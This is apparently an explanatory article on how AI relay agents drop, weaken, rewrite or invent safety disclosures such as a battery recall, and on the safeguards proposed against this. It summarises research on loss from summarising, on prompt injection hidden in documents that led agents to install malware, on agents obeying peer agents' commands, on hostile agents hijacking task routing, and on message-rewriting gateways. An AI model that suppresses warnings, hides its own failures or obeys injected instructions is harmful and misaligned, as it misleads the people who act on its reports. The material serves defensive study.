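# Compromised relay agents: how AI intermediaries drop or alter disclosures, and the safeguards proposed

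## Relay agents, disclosures and the ways a relay can fail

A relay agent is an AI agent that receives a message from one party and passes it, or its own version of it, to another. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model picks the next step towards a goal and takes it, using tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment system. Most messages between agents are routine, such as stock levels, prices, code and drafts. Occasionally a message contains a disclosure, which is a statement made so that a party further along the chain can act on it. Disclosures include warnings, restrictions, unmet conditions, conflicts of interest and admissions that something failed.

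If a relay agent omits or changes a disclosure, the recipient may go ahead with a shipment or payment that the disclosure should have stopped, and may see nothing odd in the message. This is often unintentional, since language models lose information when they summarise. A relay is compromised when its behaviour serves an attacker, either because its operator is malicious or because someone has manipulated its input.

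### Why agents pass messages through other agents

The most obvious reason for agents to work through other agents is specialisation. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who hands the planning of a trip to one agent, which then deals with the agents of hotel and train companies. Two protocols for this kind of communication already have wide support. Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), which connects agents to one another.

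Agents also split up work because a language model can read only so much text at once, and it recalls details less reliably as that text grows. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends using sub-agents to address this. A sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000, which the lead agent then works from. Anthropic warns about a related practice, in which an agent condenses its own history, because cutting too much can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. A recall notice on page nine of an inspection report could be such a detail.

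In some systems, nobody is in charge of the whole task. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that belong to different operators and pass a task along hop by hop, where a hop is one passage of a message from one agent to the next. Each agent does the part it can, picks a successor and forwards the user's original task, a list of the work completed so far, and the work that remains. This requires less planning and lets specialists join as needed, but every agent downstream (nearer to whoever must act) depends on what agents upstream (nearer to the source) chose to forward. A handoff is the text or data that one agent gives the next in place of the full upstream record.

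*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes closed multi-agent systems, which run under unified control, from open ones, where agents from different developers interact. The operator of a closed system can log every handoff and compare it with the original. In an open system, the relay may belong to an unknown party, and the original may be on a server the receiver cannot access.

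### Why a relay agent is unlike a router

Networks have always had intermediaries, such as routers, which are supposed to forward a packet's contents unchanged. *Lacan* (2026), a design for tracing abuse in anonymous networks, depends on this. It attaches check values to each encrypted packet so that the receiver accepts the packet only if its contents are unaltered.

A relay agent cannot be held to the standard of passing on every bit unchanged. If its task is to summarize a forty-page inspection report in a paragraph, or to translate German into English, it has to replace almost all of the original text. *The Syntactic-Semantic Internet* (2026) contrasts the existing internet, which measures errors by fidelity of bits, with a network of agents, which would have to measure them by fidelity of interpretation. Errors of interpretation are harder to detect because interpretations cannot be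 compared as easily as bits.

Web engineers faced a milder form of this problem. HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic, lets intermediaries reorder header fields, merge them and convert between protocol versions. In *HTTP Message Signatures*, Backman, Richer and Sporny wanted integrity checks that tolerate harmless changes and fail on harmful ones. They concluded that a strict general definition of a safe change is impractical, because different parts of a message matter to different applications. The problem is harder for relay agents because they write free prose rather than structured fields. Whether "should not ship" can safely replace "must not ship" depends on how the next agent treats the word "should".

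### A battery lot under recall

Suppose an inspection agent checks a batch of batteries and sends this disclosure: "This batch is under recall. It must not ship until the manufacturer confirms the repair. The seller may offer a refund meanwhile." A relay agent passes the news to a purchasing agent acting for a buyer who has ordered from the batch. The purchasing agent, which has never seen the original disclosure, can request dispatch, wait, or ask for a refund.

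In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) study disclosures of this type, which they call blockers. A blocker is a finding that rules out an action until someone resolves a condition. They describe it as having four parts, and the battery disclosure has all four.

| Part | In the battery disclosure | If this part alone is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | The lot must not ship | The recall becomes background information |
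| Unmet condition | Confirmation of the repair | The purchasing agent cannot tell when the hold ends |
| Responsible authority | The manufacturer | Anyone's assurance seems good enough |
| Permitted fallback | A refund meanwhile | The choice narrows to waiting or breaking the rule |

A disclosure can also fail when all its parts are still present in some form. Its force is what it requires of the receiver, and a relay can weaken that force while still mentioning the subject. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a reviewer finds that a vendor summary must not go outside the company because a security approval is missing. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the summary anyway. A search of the handoff for "approval" would have found the word. Sun and colleagues therefore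 distinguish between information that remains available and information that still directs action, and only the latter protects the buyer of the batteries.

### What a relay can do to the disclosure

The relay agent between the inspector and the purchaser can fail in six ways.

| Failure | What reaches the purchasing agent | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | "Inspection complete. The lot is in stock." | It requests dispatch, as it would for a sound lot |
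| Weaken | "There is a recall notice on this lot. You may want to check with the manufacturer." | It notes the recall and requests dispatch |
| Rewrite | "The lot must not ship by air until the manufacturer confirms the repair." | It requests dispatch by road |
| Delay | The full disclosure, two days after the lot has left | It can no longer prevent the shipment |
| Misattribute | "An online reviewer claims that this lot is under recall." | It discounts the warning |
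| Invent | The full disclosure, plus "The manufacturer confirmed the repair this morning." | It treats the hold as over |

A relay agent omits a disclosure if it drops it or, in effect, if it delays it until the recipient can no longer act on it. It alters a disclosure if it weakens, rewrites or misattributes it, which changes the disclosure's force, content, scope or source. Omission can also be partial. For example, a relay that forwards everything except the refund passes on a correct warning but still leaves the buyer worse off.

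Invention deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because it can pass a check that the original message arrived intact. In the battery case, the relay keeps every word of the original and adds one false sentence. A relay could also do the reverse and invent a recall to stop a competitor's sale.

A subtler form of misattribution than inventing a reviewer is to apply a real approval to something it doesn't cover. One handoff that Sun and colleagues collected omitted that a ticket's approval did not transfer to a copy of the ticket, so the copy appeared to be approved. Another presented an expired exception with a different scope as a precedent for going ahead. In the battery example, the relay might present a manufacturer's confirmation for last month's lot as covering this one. The worst kinds of handoff in these experiments weakened most of the blockers they carried,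 even though no attacker was involved.

Laws and colleagues assume much the same range of behaviour for a hostile agent. It can change, remove or insert entries in the list of completed work, rewrite the user's task, ignore what it receives, or hold it for any length of time. They assume it cannot forge another agent's messages. This gives only partial protection, because the relay can still misreport what the inspection agent found in a message written in its own name.

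### Three causes behind the same message

In the weakened version, the purchasing agent learns that it may want to check with the manufacturer. That wording could have arisen in quite different ways.

An honest relay may omit the recall because its operator asked for a two-line status update and the model treated the recall as one detail among several. Alternatively, someone may have planted text to steer the relay on a web page that it read along with the inspection report. This is prompt injection, which Wibowo and Polyzos describe as input that tricks a model into disregarding its original instructions. In that case, the operator is also a victim. Or the operator may earn a commission on every dispatched order and have configured the agent to play down recalls.

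The purchasing agent cannot tell these cases apart by reading the sentence. Laws and colleagues treat manipulated and malicious relays as one kind of attacker, an agent that was hostile when it joined or was compromised later. That grouping makes sense for detecting bad behaviour but is too coarse for choosing a safeguard. An honest operator whose relay was compromised by prompt injection can hand over accurate logs and remove the poisoned page, whereas a malicious operator controls the logs and any keys the relay uses to identify itself. An honest relay that loses content needs no investigation or new keys, and a fixed form with a field for each part of the disclosure might help it more.

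The value of testing also differs across the three cases. Someone who sends a relay a hundred sample recalls and counts how many survive will get a fair estimate of how much an honest relay loses. They will learn little about a malicious operator, because Laws and colleagues assume a hostile agent can change its behaviour with the situation, including by behaving well until an order worth interfering with comes along. They also expect a careful attacker to get an honest agent to deliver the false result, so in a chain of several relays, the agent that delivered a softened recall may have received it that way.

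Some operators of services that sit between agents and model providers abuse their position. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, cite a survey of 428 commercial services that route this traffic. Nine injected code into the responses, and 17 accessed credentials that the researchers had planted. These services are meant to forward model output, not summarise it, so the figures do not give a rate for relay agents.

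### An attacker on the channel

A message can arrive changed even when every agent is honest. In an agent-in-the-middle attack, someone intercepts and rewrites messages between agents without taking over the sender or the receiver. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) assume that such an attacker can read, modify, drop, delay and replay any message on a route it controls. That route may well be a commercial service. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) notes that messages under A2A or MCP can pass through relays, gateways or brokers. If messages carry no integrity check of their own, an attacker in this position can change a booking price without triggering any alert in the protocol, according to *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025).

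Security engineers have long experience with hostile channels but have had much less success with hostile endpoints. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) describes the usual assumption for internet protocols, that the machines at both ends are sound and the attacker has almost complete control of the network between them. It calls protection "extraordinarily difficult" once an end machine has been compromised.

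A relay agent is both an endpoint and part of the channel. It is an endpoint on each of its connections, and ordinary protocols trust it. But for a disclosure sent from the inspection agent to the purchasing agent, the relay is part of the channel. A defence against hostile channels may therefore cover a compromised relay if its two endpoints are the inspection agent and the purchasing agent, but not if the relay is one of those endpoints. Lun and colleagues accordingly disclaim any protection against a compromised sender or receiver.

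### Hashes, tags, signatures and TLS

Most proposed safeguards use four cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fixed-length value, called the hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing "must not ship" to "may ship" produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second message that matches a given hash. But computing a hash requires no secret, so, as Lun and colleagues stress, an attacker who changes the message can compute a new hash to go with it. A hash helps the purchasing agent only if the agent has the correct value from a source that the relay cannot tamper with.

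With a message authentication code (MAC), the inspection agent computes a tag from the message and a secret key that only it and the purchasing agent hold. The purchasing agent recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. A relay without the key cannot produce a valid tag for altered text, so the protection depends on who holds the key. In *Lacan*, the sender shares one key with the relay, and the relay shares another with the receiver, so the guarantee that the relay forwards only what the sender transmitted depends on the assumption that the relay is honest. A tag also cannot prove to outsiders that the inspection agent wrote the message, because the purchasing agent could have computed the same tag.

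To create a digital signature, the inspection agent signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This gives the purchasing agent what Rescorla and Korver call data integrity (the data received is the data sent) and data origin authentication (it came from the stated sender). It can also support non-repudiation, the ability to demonstrate both facts to a third party such as an insurer, though they caution that this is hard to achieve in practice. A valid signature does not show that the recall notice is true, and it does not help if the relay drops the notice, because the purchasing agent then has nothing to check.

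Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, keeps outsiders from reading or changing data on a connection and lets one or both ends confirm whom they have reached. Backman and colleagues note that TLS guarantees integrity and authenticity only over a single connection, and a path may consist of several independent connections.

The battery disclosure crosses two TLS connections. The inspection agent sends the recall notice to the relay over the first. The relay must decrypt the notice to summarise it, and it then sends a new message to the purchasing agent over the second. Both connections work correctly, but the purchasing agent can verify only that the text came unaltered from the relay, not what the relay received. Luo and colleagues note that, in the routing services they study, an intruder on the network would have to break the encryption or forge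 a certificate to get the plain text, whereas users choose to give it to an authorised relay. If the message waits on a server because the purchasing agent is offline, the original connection will have closed by the time the agent reads it. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026) therefore requires that receivers be able to verify source and content without that connection.

The standard remedy is to attach an integrity check to the message. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) suggests authentication codes or signatures for paths with intermediaries, to extend integrity protection beyond encryption between neighbours. This works well for a relay that forwards text unchanged, but not for one that summarises. The receiver needs the exact bytes that the source signed to verify a signature, so an accurate summary fails the check just as a forgery does. The relay therefore has to pass on the inspection agent's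 signed sentence word for word alongside the summary, and the purchasing agent has to read both.

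## How disclosures weaken with no attacker present

Honest relay agents often lose disclosures. In 2026, several groups measured loss rates in systems with no attacker, mostly on synthetic tasks. The rates ranged from almost zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the form of the handoff and the number of hops. Anyone who finds a recall notice missing needs some idea of these rates before suspecting a hostile relay.

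### Facts that stay behind

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) measured the effect of handoffs by giving the same task to one agent and to several. The agents checked customers' identities and screened for money laundering in simulated bank cases. A single agent handled some cases alone. Other cases went through a pipeline of three agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's summary, or to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns parts of a task to subagents and decides based on their written reports. Whenever an agent discovered a fact that mattered under the bank's policy, Li and Wang checked whether it appeared in any handoff on the way to the agent that had to act on it.

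Of the discovered facts that had to cross two boundaries between agents, the pipeline lost 9 of 16 and the orchestrator design lost 22 of 26 with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weights model. With gpt-4.1-mini, the pipeline lost 1 of 30 and the orchestrator design lost 1 of 18. The single agent lost nothing because its design never required it to write a handoff.

These counts are small, and the test searched the handoffs for specific words, so it could count an accurate paraphrase as a loss and a fact that had lost all its force as a success. The agents also performed poorly overall, with only 8 of 596 cases meeting the benchmark's full standard. Still, the gap between the two models is too wide to attribute to the counting, and it suggests that an operator can prevent much of this loss by choosing a better model. Li and Wang did not test a frontier model.

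The omissions led to both missed checks and false alarms. In one type of case, the subagents' reports left out a hidden owner of the customer's company in 8 of 10 runs, and the orchestrator failed to have that owner screened. In another, a customer shared a name with a politician on a watch list but had a different birth date and nationality. The reports left out the mismatch in 14 of 16 runs, so the orchestrator escalated an innocent customer's case.

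Subagents also don't always report their own failures. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that searched the web itself with an orchestrator that had to delegate each lookup to a search agent running the same model. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, average accuracy was 0.75 for the single agent and 0.66 with delegation. In one run, a search agent could not open a World Bank page because the site barred robots. It did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block.

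Stojanovska and colleagues found that telling search agents to report such failures brought only limited gains. Lost admissions explain only part of the gap. Orchestrators also garbled the questions they delegated and sometimes rejected good answers, so a disclosure can arrive word for word and still have no effect. When one search agent reported that a novel came out in 2016, the orchestrator remembered 2022 and concluded that the search agent was wrong.

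### Restrictions go before facts

Summaries lose some kinds of content more than others. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 short office scenarios containing facts the next agent needs and, in total, 72 statements limiting how it may use them, such as "for the coordinator only" or "not confirmed". A language model then scored each statement after the handoff: 1 if it was preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. The survival score is the average of these, so a score of 0.57 does not mean that 57% of the restrictions survived. In the battery recall, "must not ship" would score 1, a vague "take care with this lot" perhaps 0.35, and leaving the restriction out would score 0.

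Wang and colleagues summarise their main result as a fall from about 0.80 in free-text summaries to about 0.57 under a 25-word limit. Those figures best match DeepSeek-R1-32B, while the other two models started higher and fell further.

| Model | Restrictions, free summary | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.976 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
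| Qwen3-32B | 0.939 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

The facts survived almost intact, but 25% to 39% of the restrictions, depending on the model, disappeared altogether. This happened even though the limit of one sentence and 25 words did not require deep cuts, since the original transcripts averaged only about 29 words.

Statements about where a fact came from, such as "Alex told me this privately", scored lowest under the limit, at 0.285 for GPT-5-mini and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Expressions of doubt scored next lowest. Restrictions on the audience scored much higher, at about 0.81 for both models. If this pattern held for the battery lot, a relay short of space would keep the lot number but drop who issued the recall and how certain they were.

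Wang and colleagues found that labelling the same restrictions as instructions instead of context barely changed how often they survived. This suggests that models don't drop restrictions because they treat them as commentary and facts as substance, but the actual cause is still unknown.

The wording of a restriction also matters once it reaches an agent. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave agents a sensitive fact with a restriction, varied the restriction's strength, and counted how often the fact leaked into the output. They tested 48 outputs per model at each strength.

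| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| The fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The instruction "use discretion" failed in 73%, 50% and 38% of cases. A polite request worked nearly as well as an order if it named the act to avoid. These counts include only exact phrases and listed aliases. A second detector that also covered paraphrases found more leaks, but the sharp drop after "use discretion" remained.

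Wang and colleagues then replaced the prose with an allowlist, a field attached to each fact that names the audiences who may see it. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked nothing in 48 outputs each, and Qwen3-32B leaked in 4. When the researchers corrupted the lists to reverse or contradict the intended permissions, the three models leaked in 44, 38 and 35 outputs, about as many as with no restriction. Smaller errors caused proportionately fewer leaks. With 5% of the labels wrong, the two main models leaked in 2 and 3 outputs, and with 30% wrong, they leaked in 11 and 15.

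The researchers built the correct lists by hand from the scenarios' answer key, so the result is an upper limit on what such lists can achieve. An agent that reliably obeys a field will also obey it just as reliably when the entry is wrong.

### Mentioned but not obeyed

A blocker such as the battery recall can stay in the text but no longer prevent the action it should block. Sun and colleagues designed their experiment to detect this. One model call reviewed the full record and identified the blocker, another wrote a handoff, and a third, the executor, chose an action from the handoff without seeing the policy behind it. In all 1,296 episodes in the main analysis, the reviewer had identified the blocker correctly, so later failures did not come from missing the problem.

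Sun and colleagues measured two things in each episode. The first was whether the handoff deactivated a blocker, meaning that it no longer made the action wait for the unmet condition, either because a necessary part was missing or because the text treated the condition as a caveat. The second was whether the executor requested a forbidden action, meaning one that the original record ruled out.

| Type of handoff | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
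|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral: leaves the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression: shortens the record over several simulated hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation: presents the blocker as a change to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated low-risk framing: repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
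| Compression that keeps a fixed form | 27.8% | 0% |

Multihop compression damaged nearly every handoff, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. This is possible because deactivation is judged from the handoff's text, while forbidden actions depend on what an executor does with that text. A handoff that has lost the name of the responsible authority counts as damaged, but an executor reading it may still choose the safe option. After multihop compression, the stop status was missing or weakened in 86.1% of handoffs, but the permitted fallback in only 54.2%. Many executors could therefore still see what they were allowed to do instead, which may partly explain why there were fewer forbidden actions.

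Ownership deferral turns a named person's duty to approve into a check that the next agent may make at its own discretion. In one of the handoffs that Sun and colleagues describe, a note in memory looked like authorization, while the duty to get approval passed to nobody in particular. An agent that appears to have permission has no reason to hesitate, as it might if it had a gap in its information.

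Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and to read caveats as non-blocking. This fairly represents an agent that trusts its colleagues, but a more suspicious agent would presumably have lower forbidden-action rates. The choice of model also made a large difference. Across all types of handoff, including those that passed the blocker on in full, deactivation ranged from 2.9% for GPT-5.4 to 70.4% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both with reasoning mode off.

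### Repairing the handoff or warning the reader

Sun and colleagues then tested two remedies on 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. Two executors ran each handoff, giving 128 runs per remedy. Without any remedy, executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and requested the forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers restored all four parts of the blocker, executors recognised it in 99.2% of runs and never requested the forbidden action.

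The other remedy left the handoffs unchanged and prompted the executor to check whether it had authorization. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, almost as good a result, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still deactivated.

Suppose the purchasing agent in the battery case gets a weakened recall notice, checks for holds and declines to dispatch the lot. A warehouse agent that later reads the same notice without checking for holds may release the batteries. A company that judges its relays only by whether the purchasing agent behaved well would not learn that one of them had weakened the notice.

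Restoration is possible only if someone still holds the original. The repair in this experiment also updated the handoff's status fields and replaced its recommended action with the safe one, so the executor received the right answer in several forms. In a related test with freshly written handoffs, adding the stop status alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding the unmet condition alone left them at 73.4%. A relay with room for one sentence should state "must not ship" before explaining what the manufacturer has yet to confirm.

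### Summaries of summaries

Sun and colleagues' multihop condition simulated handoffs within a single model response. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, ran real chains of eight agents on 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played one round and left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough to state all the rules. For comparison, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. All six models did worse in the chain, even gpt-6-astra, which had the highest scores. The chains lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from keeping its own history.

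To find the source of the loss, Liu gave agents in some chains the full record of earlier rounds instead of a note. On the ten games with the largest losses for each model, these agents did about as well as a single agent that had played throughout, so changing agents does little harm by itself. In other chains, the next player still received a note of only 300 characters, but the agent writing it could read the full record of every earlier round. This recovered 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra and 70% for gpt-6.1-sol, so for these two models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one.

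It did not disappear entirely, and for a third, weaker model the same change recovered only 40%. Compressing the record to 300 characters even once lowered scores by 0.72 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale. Asking for a better note, such as a ledger of what the agent had confirmed and ruled out, changed little, but a longer note helped. For gpt-6.1-sol, 1,500-character notes written in the ordinary way did about as well as 300-character notes written from the record.

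These results apply only partly to disclosures. A recall notice reports a finished finding, whereas the agents in Liu's games mostly failed to pass on rules they had not yet worked out. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also stated it correctly in 89% of cases for gpt-6.1-sol and 87% for gpt-6-astra.

Access to the original reports matters more when a warning is visible only across several of them. Suppose three inspections in a row each find one battery cell running slightly warm, and all three cells come from the same lot. A relay that reads one report and a summary may reasonably leave out such a minor reading, and so may the next relay, so nobody downstream learns of the pattern. A relay that reads all three reports can report it. Operators can make this possible by storing the originals and giving them to whichever agent writes the next summary.

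### Survival over several hops

Even fairly reliable relays can lose many disclosures over a long chain. Suppose each relay passes a disclosure on intact with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that the disclosure survives *n* hops is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 81% after two hops, 73% after three and 59% after five. Liu's rates of 89% and 87% would give 56% and 50% after five hops. To deliver 90% of disclosures intact over five hops, each relay would have to preserve about 98%.

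The assumption of independence is convenient and probably wrong, for reasons that push the answer in different directions.

Some disclosures are more likely to survive relaying than others. Suppose half of them survive each hop with probability 0.98 because they are short and blunt, and the other half with probability 0.82 because they are long and hedged. On average, 90% survive the first hop. After five hops, 90% of the blunt ones remain but only 37% of the hedged ones, or 64% overall. The simple formula, which applies the 90% average to every hop, gives 59%. That is slightly too low for disclosures overall and much too high for the hedged ones. Relays that run the same model are likely to produce this pattern, since they tend to cut the same things.

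Damage can also build up across relays. If one relay softens "must not ship" to "You may want to check with the manufacturer", the next has less reason to keep the sentence. Figures from Sun and colleagues fit this. A light summary over one simulated hop preserved 75% of blockers, which would imply 56% after two independent hops, but their ordinary two-hop handoff preserved none. The two-hop version also used a different form, so the comparison is not clean, but it hardly supports a constant rate of loss.

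Agents occasionally recover lost content. In Liu's games, a rule missing from one note appeared in the next about 14% of the time for gpt-6.1-sol, because every agent also played the game and could rediscover the rule. If a relay chain recovered disclosures at that rate, 89% survival per hop would leave about 66% of them in place after five hops instead of 56%. Most relay chains will not recover them that often. The purchasing agent, for example, cannot inspect the batteries, and agents seldom add a missing restriction unprompted. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 40 handoffs written without any privacy cue, only 3 added language to protect the sensitive fact.

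Wang and colleagues also tracked restrictions over three real hops. When each agent received the whole of the previous handoff, the survival score fell modestly, though the data are also consistent with no fall. When agents recalled only part of it from memory, the score dropped between the first hop and the third by 0.381 for GPT-5-mini and 0.277 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Leaks did not rise steadily along the chain, because later agents sometimes lost the secret together with the restriction. Similarly, a relay in a battery chain could forget the whole message and accidentally prevent the shipment, which would make the failure look harmless.

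### What honest loss gives an attacker

Ordinary losses mainly help an attacker by providing an excuse for missing notices. Suppose honest relays lose 10% of recall notices and a compromised relay loses 20%. Over 20 recalls, an honest relay would lose two notices on average and the compromised one four. But an honest relay would lose four or more about 13% of the time, so four losses are weak evidence of compromise. An attacker who suppresses only one valuable recall in a hundred is even harder to detect, because this raises the relay's loss rate only from 10% to about 11%.

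The operator of a compromised relay may be able to weaken disclosures without tampering with individual messages. It can impose a 25-word limit, pick a model that drops caveats, or have every handoff leave approvals to the next agent. Each looks like an ordinary engineering decision, and the experiments above suggest that each would weaken a good share of disclosures. The operator could call the result a quality problem, and that explanation might be true.

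Li and Wang's bank cases suggest one possible way to distinguish accidental loss from tampering. Their agents lost facts that incriminated a customer and facts that cleared one at similar rates, whereas a relay paid per dispatched order would benefit from dropping recalls and keeping the manufacturer's confirmations. Detecting such a bias requires many cases and access to the originals, and a careful attacker could hide it by dropping a few confirmations too.

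*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates loss from tampering because explicit, checkable requirements help against loss, while tampering calls for integrity protection. In the paper's tests with Qwen3-8B, a relay that merely shortened free-text handoffs raised the share of decisions violating a user's requirement from 62.5% to 75.0%. The two remedies also support each other. In Sun and colleagues' 336 control episodes, where the handoff carried the blocker in full, no blocker lost its force. If operators required relays to copy blockers word for word, accidental losses should become rare, and a single missing recall notice would be worth investigating.

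## How a relay agent is compromised and how it alters a disclosure

An attacker who wants to suppress a recall notice must control either the relay that carries it or a link it travels over. The attacker can hide instructions in something the relay reads, send it a request through another agent it trusts too readily, add a hostile agent to an open network, or run a gateway that handles messages in plain text.

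Researchers have tested versions of all these routes. In the experiments described here, they counted harmful commands, forced refusals and wrong answers, but not how many warnings reached the party that had to act. Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did track warnings and restrictions from one agent to the next, but with no attacker present. Any estimate of how often a hostile relay could get a recalled lot shipped must therefore be inferred from related results.

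### Instructions hidden in what the relay reads

A relay that summarises an inspection report may also read the seller's product page, an email thread or a folder of old documents. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can try to give the relay instructions. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this with 18 models, none newer than July 2025. They put instructions to install malware in a document, hidden from human readers, then had an ordinary user ask the agent a question that led it to open the document. Fifteen of the 18 models installed the malware at least once, and all of them still answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

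The test favoured the attacker because the researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. They also gave the agents only a general instruction to work efficiently and securely, so a relay with specific defences should do better.

In another respect, the result may understate the risk to disclosures, because the models that resisted did so when they recognised the request as malicious. An instruction to leave a recall out of a summary looks much more like ordinary editorial guidance, so a model has less reason to refuse it.

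### Requests from another agent

Lupinacci and colleagues also tested whether models that refuse a request from a person comply when a peer agent makes it. They built a system in which one agent read documents and answered the user, and a second operated a computer terminal on the first agent's orders. The first agent read the hidden text and passed the command in it to the second.

| Source of the command | Models that ran it at least once, out of 18 |
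|---|---|
| A person | 17 |
| A document the agent retrieved | 15 |
| A peer agent | 18 |

Every model obeyed the peer, but nearly all of them also obeyed the person, which makes this weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it appears. Only a version of Llama 4 refused the person on every try and then obeyed the peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Llama 3.3 obeyed the person and the peer but refused the document.

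An earlier version of the paper reported a much wider gap. Of 17 models, 7 obeyed the person and 14 obeyed the peer, so at least 7 obeyed only the peer. That version used a single command, while the later one used six prompts and a slightly different set of models. The gap narrowed mostly because more models obeyed the person, which suggests that many of the original refusals depended on the command's wording.

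The attack through the document reader still took less effort. The researchers used urgent and misleading language to get a command past a model directly, but the document reader forwarded the bare command and the terminal operator ran it. However, the terminal operator's only job was to carry out the document reader's orders, so the experiment partly measured whether an agent follows its designer's instructions. A purchasing agent would be in much the same position if its operator told it to act on whatever the relay sends.

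Five models identified the person's command as malicious and ran it anyway. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. A relay agent might likewise log that an instruction to omit a recall looked odd, but still follow it.

The attack failed on three of the models when the researchers gave them a network-testing tool that needs only an address. The document reader forwarded an address with a malicious command attached, and the second agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. The attack worked again on all three models when the tool was a file-search program that can also launch other programs. A restricted interface can therefore block an attack by leaving no room for the attacker's instruction. It may also leave no room for a recall notice, so a designer who narrows the channel between two agents needs to include a field for warnings.

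### A hostile agent in an open network

In an open network, an attacker can add their own agent and wait for it to be sent tasks. In the systems that Laws and colleagues study, agents list their capabilities in a registry. The user sends a task to the agent whose listed capabilities match it best, and each agent uses a language model to choose the next agent from its neighbours' listings. An agent advertised as a specialist in recall notices would probably receive them.

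AgentNet, the system that Laws and colleagues attacked, adjusts agents' capability scores during a training phase according to who contributed to correct answers. It then freezes the scores, because there is no answer key once real work begins. This should hold back a newcomer that exaggerates its skills, but a hostile agent that behaves well in training keeps its good score afterwards. Certificates have a similar limit. They can establish which agent is speaking and whether it may take part, but they can't stop an authorised agent from lying about a battery.

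A hostile agent can also draw more traffic to itself. In one attack, the agent rewrote the user's task to name itself as coordinator, so that the other agents had to send their work through it. With OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, tasks that reached the attacker took 12.3 times as many hops as normal. The attack was meant to waste time and tokens, but a relay in this position would also receive most of the disclosures in the system and could selectively suppress them.

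### A gateway that rewrites messages

An attacker who runs a gateway can read and change whatever passes through it without compromising any agent, because each TLS connection ends at the gateway. The survey that Luo and colleagues cite found commercial routing services that inject code into responses, but it did not measure whether any of these services removed warnings.

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, measured what an attacker can achieve by controlling only the messages that reach one agent, the victim. This agent-in-the-middle attacker cannot tamper with the agents, their tools or any other link. It knows the task, but not which models the agents run or how they connect. The attacker uses a language model to read each intercepted message, judge how well its previous attempts advanced the attacker's goal, and write new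 instructions for the victim. The victim then passes the attacker's content to other agents, which have no reason to distrust the victim.

In the battery case, the relay could be the victim. It would receive "The lot passed inspection" in place of the recall notice, summarise that sentence accurately and send it on. An audit of the relay alone would find no error.

He et al. tested attacks with two kinds of goal. The first was to make the system produce a specific wrong output. On multiple-choice questions, this was an answer shifted by four letters, so that A became E. On programming tasks, it was an added function that scans the names of the user's files. The second goal was to make the system reply that it cannot help. They ran the attacks in AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for building groups of agents, mostly with GPT-4o.

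They also varied who could talk to whom. In a chain, each of three agents writes only to the next. In a tree, two pairs of agents each discuss the question and report to a parent, and the parents decide. In a complete network, three agents all talk to one another. In a random network, the links among four agents change with every question.

| Goal and framework | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
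|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics answer, AutoGen | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| Wrong physics answer, Camel | 77.4% | 52.3% | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Added function (MBPP programming tasks), AutoGen | 96.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 76.8% |
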